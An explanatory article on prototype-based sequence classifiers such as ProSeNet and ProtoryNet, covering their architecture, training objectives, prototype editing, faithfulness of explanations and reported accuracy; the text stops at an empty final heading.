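# Prototype-based sequence models and the interpretability of recurrent networks

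## What do a recurrent network, a prototype and a faithful explanation mean?

Prototype-based sequence models are neural networks that classify ordered data, such as a text, a heart trace or a vehicle's fault log, by comparing it with a small set of reference cases called prototypes. The network learns the prototypes during training, and the user sees them as the reason for each output, for example that a review is negative because it resembles a particular negative review. Most such models pair the prototypes with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one element at a time. Recurrent networks classify sequences well, but their internal workings are hard to interpret, and prototypes are one attempt to make their outputs easier to understand.

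The resemblance between a review and the prototype shown on the screen may not be what produced the output, and it may not help anyone predict what the model will do with the next review. Judging this requires defining some terms, starting with the recurrent network.

### From seven words to one vector

A lecture from Stanford (2022) uses a seven-word film review, "overall I enjoyed the movie a lot", which a classifier should label positive. The model first converts each word into a list of numbers, a vector x_t, where t is the word's position. It also carries a second vector from step to step, the hidden state h. At each word it computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the current word:

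h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t)

The network applies the same function f at every step. In the simplest version, f multiplies both vectors by learned weights, adds the results and squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. h_1 depends only on "overall", h_3 on "overall I enjoyed", and h_7 on the whole review. The basic way to classify the review is to pass h_7, as a summary, to a final layer that turns it into a probability for each label. The part of the model that produces such a summary is called the encoder, and the summary is called the sequence's embedding.

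A simple recurrent network overwrites its state at every step, and early words tend to lose their influence. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common variant, adds a separate cell state with a nearly linear update. *Recurrent Batch Normalization* (2016) explains that this update lets the training signal flow back through many steps more easily. Learned gates control what enters the cell, what stays there and what passes into the hidden state, so the cell can hold information for a long time.

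It is hard to read a reason from h_7 because it is typically a list of several hundred numbers, none of which alone stands for "enjoyed". Each word shifts many of the numbers and each number responds to many words, a many-to-many relation that *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) identifies as an obstacle to interpreting them. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, did find individual LSTM cells that tracked the length of a line, or whether a quotation or bracket was still open. But most units have no clear interpretation, according to *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), which also cites evidence that the readable units matter no more to performance than the rest. Looking only at the readable cells could therefore give quite a wrong picture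 of how the network works.

### Reasoning from cases

Case-based reasoning offers a way around the problem. A physician diagnoses a patient by recalling earlier patients, and a mechanic recalls cars with the same symptoms. Both examples come from *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019), which brought the method to recurrent networks with a model named ProSeNet. In the film review example, if h_7 lies close to the embedding of a known review, the model can display that review for people to read, so nobody has to decode h_7.

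The technique came from image recognition. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Its encoder compresses a 784-pixel image into an embedding z of 40 numbers. The model also holds 15 prototypes, p_1 to p_15, which are vectors of the same length, and computes the squared distance ‖z − p_j‖² to each one. A weighted sum of those distances gives the score for each digit. Large distances mean little resemblance, so the important weights are negative. For example, the prototype that looks like a 4 has a weight of −21.75 for the class "4", so an image far from that prototype is unlikely to be classified as a 4.

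A prototype of this kind is itself only 40 numbers, as unreadable as h_7. Li and colleagues therefore trained a decoder, a second network that turns an embedding back into a picture. Their training procedure minimises four quantities together:

- the classification error;
- the decoder's error in reconstructing the training images;
- R1, the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest training example;
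- R2, the average squared distance from each training example to its nearest prototype.

The last two terms are both useful. When Li and colleagues removed R1 in a second experiment, on pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images. When they removed only R2, some prototypes were nearly alike and the set no longer covered the data.

Accuracy fell only slightly. The digit model reached 99.22% on test images, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network (the standard design for images), and the car model reached 93.5%, compared with 94.2%. Digits are an easy problem, though, and the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes from natural photographs, which are harder.

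Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, dropped the decoder and compared parts of images instead of whole ones. Their model, ProtoPNet, identifies 200 species of bird. A convolutional encoder turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, one for each patch, and each species has ten prototypes the size of a single patch. For every prototype the model finds the closest patch in the new photograph and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score:

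similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant, and the score rises as the distance shrinks. Other models use a score between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each prototype's similarity score by its weight for a species to get that prototype's contribution, then adds the contributions to get the species' total. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for similarity to a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 for a prototypical wing. The model weighted and summed these scores, did the same for the other species, and identified the bird correctly.

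Chen and colleagues used projection so that the prototypes could be displayed. After a round of training, they replaced each prototype vector with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. Each prototype is then the embedding of a piece of a real photograph, which the model can show. Moving the vectors could change the model's predictions, but they proved that, under certain assumptions, the predictions stay the same if the moves are small and the winning class has a sufficient lead. They then refitted the final weights.

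The effect of ProtoPNet's prototype layer on accuracy depended on the encoder. On the bird photographs, adding the layer lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 78.0% with the ResNet-152 encoder, the largest loss, but raised it from 74.6% to 76.1% with VGG-16. These results suggest that a prototype layer doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

The word "prototype" has another meaning in few-shot learning, where a model must recognise a class from a handful of labelled examples. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), each class has exactly one prototype, which is the mean of the embeddings of its examples. This mean works for classification, but it need not match any real example that could be shown to a user. The prototypes of Li and Chen, by contrast, stay close to real training examples because the explanation depends on that closeness.

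### Built-in explanations and explanations fitted afterwards

The more common approach is to train a network for accuracy alone and explain it afterwards, for instance with a simpler model that imitates its outputs or a heat map of the inputs that influenced them. Researchers call these explanations post hoc. ProtoPNet's explanation is built in, because the network uses the similarity scores to calculate its prediction.

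Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who co-wrote both of the image papers, made the general case for built-in explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her main argument is that if a separate explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation worth having alongside a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users usually can't tell where.

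An explanation can agree with a model's outputs and still be unfaithful to how the model computes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black, even though the original model does not use race.

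Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, calling it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Rudin points out that three simple rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system with more than 130 inputs. Rudin suggested that for certain high-stakes decisions the law might forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the proposal and puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box.

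Rudin's logical argument seems right. The argument about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful variables such as age. Rudin concedes that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but uses ProtoPNet to show that an interpretable model can be accurate there too. For text and signals, the evidence has to come from sequence models.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, raise the more basic objection that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it. Their example is attention. An attention layer gives each word's hidden state a weight and passes on the weighted average, and many researchers had presented the weights as a guide to which words mattered. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, shifted the attention in one negative film review from "waste" to "was" and left the output unchanged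 at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this test had detached the weights from the network that computes them, and that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. But they too trained networks with similar outputs and different attention. The dispute continues over transformers, the architecture behind current language models, where Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend a causal role for attention. These doubts gave researchers a reason to look for other kinds of built-in explanation.

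Prototypes have an advantage here, since a similar case tells the user more than a highlighted word does, but they need the same testing. Anyone can check ProtoPNet's arithmetic from the similarity scores onwards. However, the embeddings behind those scores come from an ordinary deep encoder, which may place two things close together for reasons no person would guess. Later attacks on ProtoPNet exploited this. Li and colleagues claimed only that their design lets people "partially trace the path of classification".

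### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two, and they illustrate why with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. The system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the silly ones, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its output, even if one happens to land on a plausible word such as "enjoyed" in a correctly classified review.

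Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model works.

A model's simulatability is how well a person can predict its output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it with two tests. In the forward test, participants studied examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output on new inputs, once before seeing explanations of the examples and once after. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with its output and then predicted the model's output on an altered version, with and without an explanation of the original. In both tests, any gain in accuracy is the explanation's effect. Participants also rated the explanations, but the ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual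 test, so ratings are a poor substitute for measuring simulatability even when the goal is human understanding.

To assess faithfulness, researchers have to test the model itself. One common method is the deletion test, which removes the evidence that an explanation cites and measures how much the prediction changes. If a model calls the film review positive because of "enjoyed", then deleting "enjoyed" should change the prediction. The test assumes that the parts of an input contribute more or less independently, which is doubtful for a recurrent network because it mixes every word into everything after it. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, and they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. For example, a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. There is still no agreed scale. *Enhancing Understanding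 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

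## How does a recurrent network classify a sequence by comparing it with stored examples?

ProSeNet (prototype sequence network), published by Ming and colleagues in 2019, keeps an ordinary recurrent network and changes only what comes after it. A standard classifier passes the last hidden state to a layer that outputs probabilities. ProSeNet first measures how close that state is to each of its prototypes, and the final layer receives only those measurements. A 2020 Bosch patent application by Xu, Ren and Ming, *System and Method for Interpretable Sequence and Time-Series Data Modeling*, describes the same model and adds some details of its training.

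### From the last hidden state to a probability

The encoder reads the whole sequence and produces one embedding, e. This is normally the hidden state after the last element, although Xu and colleagues also allow the LSTM's cell state. The encoder can be an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler gated network) or a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sequence both forwards and backwards. The model also holds k prototypes, p_1 to p_k, which are vectors of the same length as e. It gives each one a similarity score:

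a_i = exp(−‖e − p_i‖²)

The score is 1 when e and p_i are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. A distance of 0.5 gives a score of 0.78, a distance of 1 gives 0.37, and a distance of 2 gives 0.02.

The final layer holds a table of weights, W, with a row for each class and a column for each prototype. It computes the class scores z and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

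z = Wa

probability of class c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

Here C is the number of classes. Each score z_c is the sum of one contribution from each prototype. A review far from all the prototypes gets a score near zero for every class, so the model gives the classes nearly equal probabilities, which is sensible for an unfamiliar review.

Unlike the digit classifier of Li and colleagues, ProSeNet converts distances into similarities. This allowed Ming and colleagues to require every weight in W to be zero or positive, so a prototype can add to a class's score but never subtract from it.

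Requiring nonnegative weights doesn't limit the probabilities the model can produce. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to all of a prototype's weights leaves every probability unchanged. Any table with negative weights therefore has an equivalent without them. In a two-class model, for example, ProSeNet represents evidence against the positive class as evidence for the negative class.

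Ming and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review, "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", which the model classifies as negative. The explanation lists two prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight for "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| good food but worst service | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

The contributions add up to 1.78. If no other prototype contributes anything, the score for "positive" is 0, and the probability of "negative" is exp(1.78) / (exp(1.78) + exp(0)), or about 86%. The first prototype alone would give 81%. The model's actual probability may differ, because it adds up contributions from all its prototypes and the explanation shows only the closest ones.

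The prototype "service is really slow" scores less than half as much as "Good food but worst service", even though most people would probably say it nearly copies the second half of the review. The encoder compresses the entire review into e before any comparison, so a prototype has to resemble the review as a whole. "Good food but worst service" moves from praise to complaint, as the review does, and a list of positive and negative words would miss that contrast. Xu and colleagues found several prototypes of this kind, built around a contrast word such as "but", as well as short stock phrases and strings of brief compliments that end in exclamation marks.

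A single match can't make the model very confident. A similarity score never exceeds 1, so a prototype with a weight of 2.1 can add at most 2.1 to a class's score, which on its own gives a probability of 89% in a two-class model. Reaching 99% requires a lead of about 4.6 over the other class, which takes several matching prototypes with weights of this size.

### The five parts of the training objective

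Training adjusts the encoder, the prototypes and the weights together. It minimises a total of five terms:

Loss = CE + λ_c R_c + λ_e R_e + λ_d R_d + λ_1 ‖W‖_1

Each λ sets how much its term counts. The developer chooses the values by cross-validation, which means trying several and checking the results on data held out from training.

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error. For each training sequence, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives the pizza review an 86% probability of being negative, the cross-entropy is 0.15 when the correct label is "negative" and 1.94 when it is "positive", which got the remaining 14%. Without this term, training could produce neatly arranged prototypes without using the labels at all.

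R_d is the diversity term. It looks at every pair of prototypes and penalises those closer together than a threshold d_min, which Xu and colleagues set to 1.0 or 2.0:

R_d = sum over pairs of max(0, d_min − ‖p_i − p_j‖)²

With a threshold of 1.0, the penalty is only 0.01 for two prototypes 0.9 apart, but 0.64 for two that are 0.2 apart. The penalty is needed because training tends to produce near-duplicates once there are more than two or three times as many prototypes as classes. When the researchers removed it from a model with 100 prototypes and plotted the similarity scores between prototypes and test reviews, most of the prototypes showed almost the same pattern. An explanation from such a model could list one reason several times in slightly different words. Removing the penalty also reduced accuracy on restaurant reviews when the number of prototypes was large, and on protein sequences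 at every number tested.

The clustering term R_c and the evidence term R_e apply Li and colleagues' R2 and R1, respectively, to sequences. The clustering term pulls each training sequence towards its nearest prototype. Without a nearby prototype, a sequence would have similarity scores close to zero, and no prototype could be given as a reason for its classification. The evidence term pulls each prototype towards its nearest training sequence, which keeps prototypes out of regions with no real sequences. A prototype in such a region may still help the model separate the classes, but any training example shown in its place would be misleading because none resembles it.

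Finding the training sequence nearest to a prototype requires encoding the whole training set, which is too slow to do at every training step. Xu and colleagues therefore search only the current batch, the small random sample used for that step. This makes the evidence term a rough approximation, because a prototype's true nearest neighbour is usually outside the batch.

The sparsity term, ‖W‖_1, is the sum of all the weights. As the softmax argument above implies, a prototype with weights of 3.1 for "negative" and 1.0 for "positive" has the same effect as one with 2.1 and 0, but the first would look to a reader like evidence for both classes. The sparsity term penalizes the second version less, so in a two-class model each prototype ends up supporting only one class. With more classes, a prototype can still support more than one. Li and colleagues had no such term, and one of their prototypes,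 which looked like a 2, also had large weights for 7 and 8. They could explain this from the picture, because a 2 without its tail resembles a 7. Such a mixture would be much harder to interpret if the prototype were a sentence.

The terms partly conflict. For example, the diversity term spreads the prototypes out, while the evidence term keeps them near the data. The best balance differs between tasks, and Xu and colleagues set the clustering weight to zero for proteins.

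An independent reimplementation suggests that the terms can be hard to balance. In *TensorFlow-ProSeNet*, the developer rgmyr trained a version on recorded heartbeats, about 83% of which were normal, and the weights kept collapsing until every prototype supported "normal". Neither changing the strength of the terms nor training the encoder first helped, even though the encoder alone had reached about 95% accuracy. The code is unfinished and had an earlier bug in the diversity term, so the problem may well be in the code and not the method.

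### Turning prototypes back into words

A decoder like the one Li and colleagues used might turn a text prototype into a meaningless sentence, and training it is expensive. ProSeNet therefore uses projection, as ProtoPNet does. It repeats the step every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), typically every four:

p_i ← the embedding r(x) closest to p_i, over all training sequences x

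Here r is the encoder. Ordinary training then resumes from the new positions, and the two steps alternate until training ends. Projecting only at intervals saves computation, because each projection has to encode the entire training set. But a prototype is an exact match for its sentence only right after a projection, because the encoder keeps changing during training and soon gives the same sentence a slightly different embedding.

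ProtoPNet, the bird classifier, assigns each prototype to a species and projects it only onto images of that species. ProSeNet does not assign prototypes to classes in advance, and its projection formula searches all the training sequences regardless of label. A prototype's learned weights alone determine which classes it counts as evidence for.

A training sequence is often longer than an explanation needs to be. If the review nearest a prototype is "we went on a Friday and the service is really slow", for example, the first seven words probably have little to do with the label, but the reader has to work that out alone. Ming and colleagues therefore added a step that simplifies the sequence. It searches for a subsequence (the original with some elements removed) whose embedding is still close to the prototype, with a preference for short ones.

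Checking every possibility is out of the question. A 24-word review has 2^24 subsequences, nearly 17 million, and there are tens of thousands of reviews. The model uses a beam search, which follows only a few promising options at a time:

1. Find the w training sequences closest to the prototype. Xu and colleagues set w to 3.
2. Make every version of these that has one element fewer. Three reviews of 24 words yield at most 72.
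3. Score the shortened versions and keep the best w.
4. Repeat until no further deletion improves the score, then set the prototype to the embedding of the best subsequence found.

On Yelp restaurant reviews, this shortened the average prototype by about a quarter, from 20.1 words to 15.1, without a significant change in accuracy. The prototypes in the pizza example, at four and five words, are much shorter than average. On proteins, the reduction was more than half.

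As rgmyr points out, the original paper is somewhat ambiguous about whether the model simplifies its prototypes during training or only when displaying them. In the second case, users would read one text while the model compared the input with another. Xu and colleagues describe simplification as a modified projection, in which the shortened text's embedding becomes the prototype, so the displayed words are the ones the model uses. However, the prototype may then no longer be text that a customer wrote. The search can delete words from the middle of a sentence, and only the encoder's measure of distance stops it from deleting one that a human reader would need.

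*Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024), a review, warns that ProSeNet may be practical only for short sequences, because the computation needed for training grows with the square of sequence length. According to the patent application, this quadratic growth comes from the beam search, an optional step that replaced an exponential search. Xu and colleagues omitted the beam search for heartbeats but used it on proteins of up to 512 amino acids. The warning therefore seems too broad, though it would apply to sequences of many thousands of steps.

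### Changing the prototypes by hand

Because the prototypes are readable, someone who knows the subject but not machine learning can correct them, which Ming and colleagues call steering. A user can revise a prototype, delete it, or create a new one, for instance by typing "food is good" as a typical positive remark.

The model then needs further training, since the encoder has adapted to the old set. During this fine-tuning the sentences stay fixed and the vectors do not. After each update to the encoder, the model recomputes every prototype directly from its text:

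p_i = r(seq_i)

where seq_i is the sentence the user has approved. The usual gradient updates to the prototypes stop, and so does projection, which would otherwise replace the user's sentence with a training example. The encoder has to learn embeddings that classify well given these particular reference cases. The user can inspect the result and repeat the process.

The procedure lets a user set a prototype's wording, but its weights still come from the training data. A user who adds "food is good" expects it to count as positive, and it very likely will. However, if the new prototype does not help to classify reviews, the sparsity term may reduce its weight to almost zero.

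Xu and colleagues tried the procedure on a Yelp model with 80 prototypes that carried meaningful weight. For each prototype whose matches had seemed wrong to volunteers in a user study, they examined the closest reviews. If those reviews disagreed in sentiment, the researchers deleted the prototype. If the reviews agreed but the prototype was misleading, they replaced it with a clearer sentence from among them. They revised 13 prototypes and deleted five. After fine-tuning, test accuracy was effectively unchanged, at 0.1% higher.

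Almost a quarter of the prototypes changed and the predictions got no worse overall, which is reassuring for anyone who wants cleaner explanations. But it also suggests that the encoder can adapt to many different sets of prototypes. If so, accuracy is a poor guide to whether an edit was good, and somebody still has to read the prototypes to judge them.

In *ProtoSteer* (2019), the same research group built an interface that lets experts inspect and edit the prototypes without relying on a model developer. In case studies on review sentiment and vehicle fault logs, the experts produced more concise prototypes with similar accuracy. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the retraining as a way to improve performance, but the reported benefit was more readable prototypes.

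A user of ProSeNet learns the effect of an edit only after fine-tuning. With *ProtoExplorer* (2023), a tool for detecting deepfake videos with a different prototype model, an analyst who deletes or swaps a prototype sees the change in performance on separate test data within a few seconds, before confirming the edit. This would be a useful safeguard for sequence models too, although it can't show how well the encoder would adapt with more training.

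### What the prototypes cost in accuracy

Ming and colleagues tested ProSeNet's text classification on about 106,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp. They used a two-class task, which counted reviews with three or more stars as positive, and a five-class task, which required the model to predict the exact number of stars. ProSeNet started with 100 prototypes for two classes and 200 for five. Xu and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary one-directional and bidirectional LSTMs, so using prototypes seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all, on this data.

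However, all the reviews were under 25 words long. The researchers chose this limit because people find short texts easier to compare, but it also makes the task easier for the model, since one vector can summarise a sentence or two far more completely than it can a full page.

Accuracy also rises with the number of prototypes, steeply at first, and levels off beyond about 40 for the Yelp reviews and about 100 for proteins. Xu and colleagues recommend starting with one prototype per class and adding more until accuracy barely improves, because a longer list is harder to understand. Even the 80 prototypes of the edited Yelp model, at around 15 words each, would total only about 1,200 words, a tiny fraction of the training data.

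Other researchers have reported less favourable results for ProSeNet. *ProtoryNet* (2020) introduced a rival model that matches prototypes sentence by sentence. The paper compared ProSeNet with a plain LSTM and a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, on six sets of reviews. Wei and Zhu (2025), in *ProtoLens*, list the same ProSeNet scores for five of these data sets and add DBPedia, where the task is to assign a topic, and a collection of consumer complaints.

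| Data set | ProSeNet | Plain LSTM | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 86.3% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Amazon (products) | 87.5% | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 86.9% | 87.7% | 78.5% |
| Hotels | 93.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% |
| Steam (video games) | 83.4% | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| DBPedia (topics) | 98.4% | not reported | 99.3% |
| Consumer complaints | 87.8% | not reported | 93.0% |

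ProSeNet trails the plain LSTM by 0.8 to 3 percentage points on all six review sets. Both papers proposed a competing model and may not have tuned ProSeNet as carefully as its inventors did, so the true gap could be smaller. Bag of words beats ProSeNet on four of the eight data sets and is also easy to interpret, because each word has a single weight that anyone can look up. A prototype model is easier to justify where word order matters, as in "good food but worst service", than where a few words determine the label.

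Prototype matching greatly reduced accuracy in a different design. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *ProtoSemImage*, represented documents as coloured images and classified them by their distance from prototype images. When they kept the representation and replaced only the distance-based matching with an ordinary classifier, accuracy rose by 20.6 points. Their matching procedure has little in common with ProSeNet's, but the result suggests that a prototype layer's effect on accuracy has to be measured for each design.

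The explanations are also less useful for longer texts. Wei and Zhu argue that prototypes for whole texts or sentences are too coarse when a text mixes several opinions, as in their example of a film review that praises the visuals but calls the plot predictable. ProSeNet can handle one such contrast in a short review if it has learned a prototype with the same kind of contrast. But a long review may contain a dozen separate judgements, all covered by a single similarity score. The user sees the two texts and a number such as 0.69, but not which words in one correspond to which words in the other.

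## How can an explanation show which part of a sequence matched?

A single similarity score for a whole review gives little indication of which part matched. In *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories*, Hong, Wang and Baek (2020) give the example of a ten-sentence restaurant review in which the reviewer describes a long wait, praises the food, complains about a rude waiter and concludes that the meal was not worth the money. They argue that prototypes for text should be single sentences, because it is easy to see why "The food is very delicious!" resembles "Great food!".

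ProtoryNet compares each sentence separately with the prototypes, so the explanation can pair every sentence with the prototype it matched. It then combines the matches into one output using an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that is itself hard to interpret.

### One prototype for each sentence

ProSeNet places its prototypes after the recurrent network, and ProtoryNet places them before it. The model classifies a review in five steps:

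1. It splits the text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks.
2. An encoder turns each sentence into an embedding of 512 numbers. This is Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a transformer that Google had already trained on other text.
3. The model computes a similarity score between each sentence and each prototype.
4. For each sentence, it keeps only the highest score and sets the others to zero. The prototype with that score is the sentence's active prototype.
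5. An LSTM reads the matches in order, and a few further layers turn its output into a number between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive).

The similarity score between sentence t and prototype k depends on the distance d between their vectors:

s_(t,k) = exp(−d(e_t, p_k) / 10)

This falls much more slowly than ProSeNet's score. A distance of 1 gives 0.90 instead of 0.37, and a distance of 2 gives 0.82 instead of 0.02. Training pushes the prototypes to be at least 1 apart, so a sentence identical to one prototype could still score 0.90 for another. The score is therefore useful for identifying the closest prototype, but its size is not very informative.

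Picking the highest score is an all-or-nothing step, which ordinary gradient-based training can't handle. Hong and colleagues approximate it with a very sharp softmax. They multiply a sentence's scores by a constant γ of at least a million, apply the softmax function, and multiply the result by the original scores, entry by entry:

match_t = softmax(γ s_t) × s_t

If the two highest scores are 0.905 and 0.904, multiplying them by a million turns the difference of 0.001 into 1,000. The softmax then gives the first prototype a weight of practically 1 and the others practically 0, so the LSTM receives a row of zeros with a single 0.905 in it.

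This rule makes the explanations much shorter. A four-sentence review and 200 prototypes produce 800 similarity scores, but the user only has to look at four matches. Keeping all the scores raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on six sets of reviews. However, the rule hides near-ties. In the example above, the user would see only the prototype that scored 0.001 higher, even if the second-closest prototype expressed the opposite opinion.

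### How ProtoryNet learns its prototypes

The training objective has three terms:

Loss = L_acc + α L_div + β L_proto

L_acc is the mean squared difference between the output and the correct label. L_proto is the average distance from each training sentence to its nearest prototype, so it does the same job as ProSeNet's clustering term. L_div keeps the prototypes apart:

L_div = σ(δ − d_min)

Here d_min is the distance between the two closest prototypes, δ is the desired minimum distance, which Hong and colleagues set to 1, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. ProSeNet's penalty applies to every pair of prototypes closer than a threshold and falls to zero at that threshold. ProtoryNet's applies only to the closest pair and declines gradually, from 0.73 for identical prototypes to 0.50 at a distance of 1 and 0.12 at a distance of 3, so it keeps pushing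 prototypes apart well beyond the desired minimum.

Before training, ProtoryNet clusters all the training sentences and initialises its prototypes with the most central sentence of each cluster. During training, it projects each prototype onto the nearest training sentence every ten epochs. It has no equivalent of ProSeNet's evidence term, which pulls each prototype towards real data.

### Accuracy and the pretrained encoder

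Hong and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of ProtoryNet, in which the sentence encoder learns along with the rest of the model, and a frozen version, in which the encoder stays as Google supplied it. They compared both with a plain LSTM, ProSeNet, and DistilBERT, a compact transformer with no built-in explanation.

| Data set | DistilBERT | ProtoryNet, fine-tuned | ProtoryNet, frozen | ProSeNet | Plain LSTM |
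|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.1% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Amazon | 94.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| Yelp | 96.7% | 96.2% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 90.3% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 86.9% | 87.7% |
| Hotels | 97.6% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 94.9% |
| Steam | 95.5% | 92.4% | 87.6% | 83.4% | 86.4% |

The fine-tuned version beats ProSeNet and the plain LSTM on all six data sets and trails DistilBERT by an average of 1.9 points. In the published results, the frozen version beats the plain LSTM on two data sets, ties on two and loses on two, including a loss of more than ten points on Rotten Tomatoes. The paper nevertheless claims that the frozen version also outperforms the plain LSTM.

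The comparison with ProSeNet does not isolate the effect of matching sentence by sentence, because the two models also use different encoders. ProtoryNet's encoder has more than 256 million parameters and was pretrained on a large body of text, while the rest of the model has only about 68,000 parameters. ProSeNet's encoder was a two-layer LSTM with 128 units per layer and was not pretrained. ProtoryNet's lead could come from its prototypes, its encoder or both. Fine-tuning the encoder raised ProtoryNet's accuracy by 1.2 to 11 points, about as much as the fine-tuned model's lead over ProSeNet, so the encoder clearly matters a lot. Training ProSeNet with the same encoder would have helped separate the two effects, but the comparison did not include this.

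Hong and colleagues also split the reviews by length, using ProSeNet's original limit of 25 words. They used the frozen version of ProtoryNet for this test.

| Data set | Share of short reviews | ProSeNet, short | ProtoryNet, short | ProSeNet, long | ProtoryNet, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.17% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Amazon | 6.02% | 90.8% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 89.3% |
| Yelp | 8.85% | 94.3% | 86.3% | 93.1% | 94.9% |
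| Rotten Tomatoes | 65.52% | 87.5% | 75.1% | 85.9% | 80.9% |
| Hotels | 2.11% | 100% | 100% | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| Steam | 23.75% | 79.1% | 86.0% | 84.8% | 88.1% |

ProtoryNet performs better on long reviews in every dataset except Rotten Tomatoes. On short reviews, ProSeNet performs better in three datasets and worse only in Steam. The two models tie on short reviews in the IMDB and hotel data, but these ties mean little because each dataset contains fewer than a hundred such reviews. This pattern fits the argument that a single vector is a poor summary of a long text. It also shows a weakness of sentence matching on short reviews, which may have only one or two sentences, so one bad match can decide the result. In a long review, the other sentences can make up for it.

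ProtoryNet also works with more than two classes. With 20 prototypes, it reached 99.1% on a four-topic version of DBPedia and 92.7% on consumer complaints. It beat ProSeNet but not the bag-of-words classifier, so neither prototype model seems necessary for sorting texts by topic.

### From 200 prototypes to a single page

All these models started with 200 prototypes, but most of the prototypes were useless. In the Amazon model, 92 prototypes were not the closest match for any sentence in the validation data, while a single prototype was the closest match for more than 40% of sentences. Hong and colleagues suspect that once a few prototypes cover the data, the diversity term pushes the spare ones away from them and into regions without sentences.

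The researchers therefore pruned the models by removing every prototype that was active for less than a chosen share of validation sentences. They then froze the encoder and the remaining prototypes and retrained the LSTM and the final layers. With a threshold of 0.5%, the Amazon model kept 14 prototypes and its accuracy stayed at 91.8%. The smallest sets that preserved the fine-tuned models' accuracy had 7 prototypes for hotels, 8 for IMDB, 14 for Amazon, 15 for Yelp, 17 for Steam and 23 for Rotten Tomatoes. Starting with 100 or 400 prototypes gave similar results, so developers can start with more than they need and prune.

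A short list of prototypes helps anyone who wants to check the whole model, since 15 sentences fit on half a page, but it also makes the individual matches looser. The IMDB model has to assign every sentence of every film review to one of eight prototype sentences. It can do this accurately because fine-tuning moves the embeddings of sentences towards the prototypes they match. The encoder has probably learned to sort sentences into a few groups that are useful for predicting the label, so the small number of prototypes does not mean that film reviews contain only eight kinds of sentence.

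The 15-prototype Yelp model has several matches of this sort. It pairs a complaint about a sticky table with a prototype about an inexperienced server, which matches it in tone but not in subject. It also pairs "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" with a prototype from a customer who would rather spend "that kind of money" somewhere with good service. Both sentences are about price, but one is favorable and the other isn't. In a survey, people agreed with ProtoryNet's matches more often than with ProSeNet's. However, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity score is not explained. The user can see which two sentences matched but has to work out why.

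### Reading a trajectory

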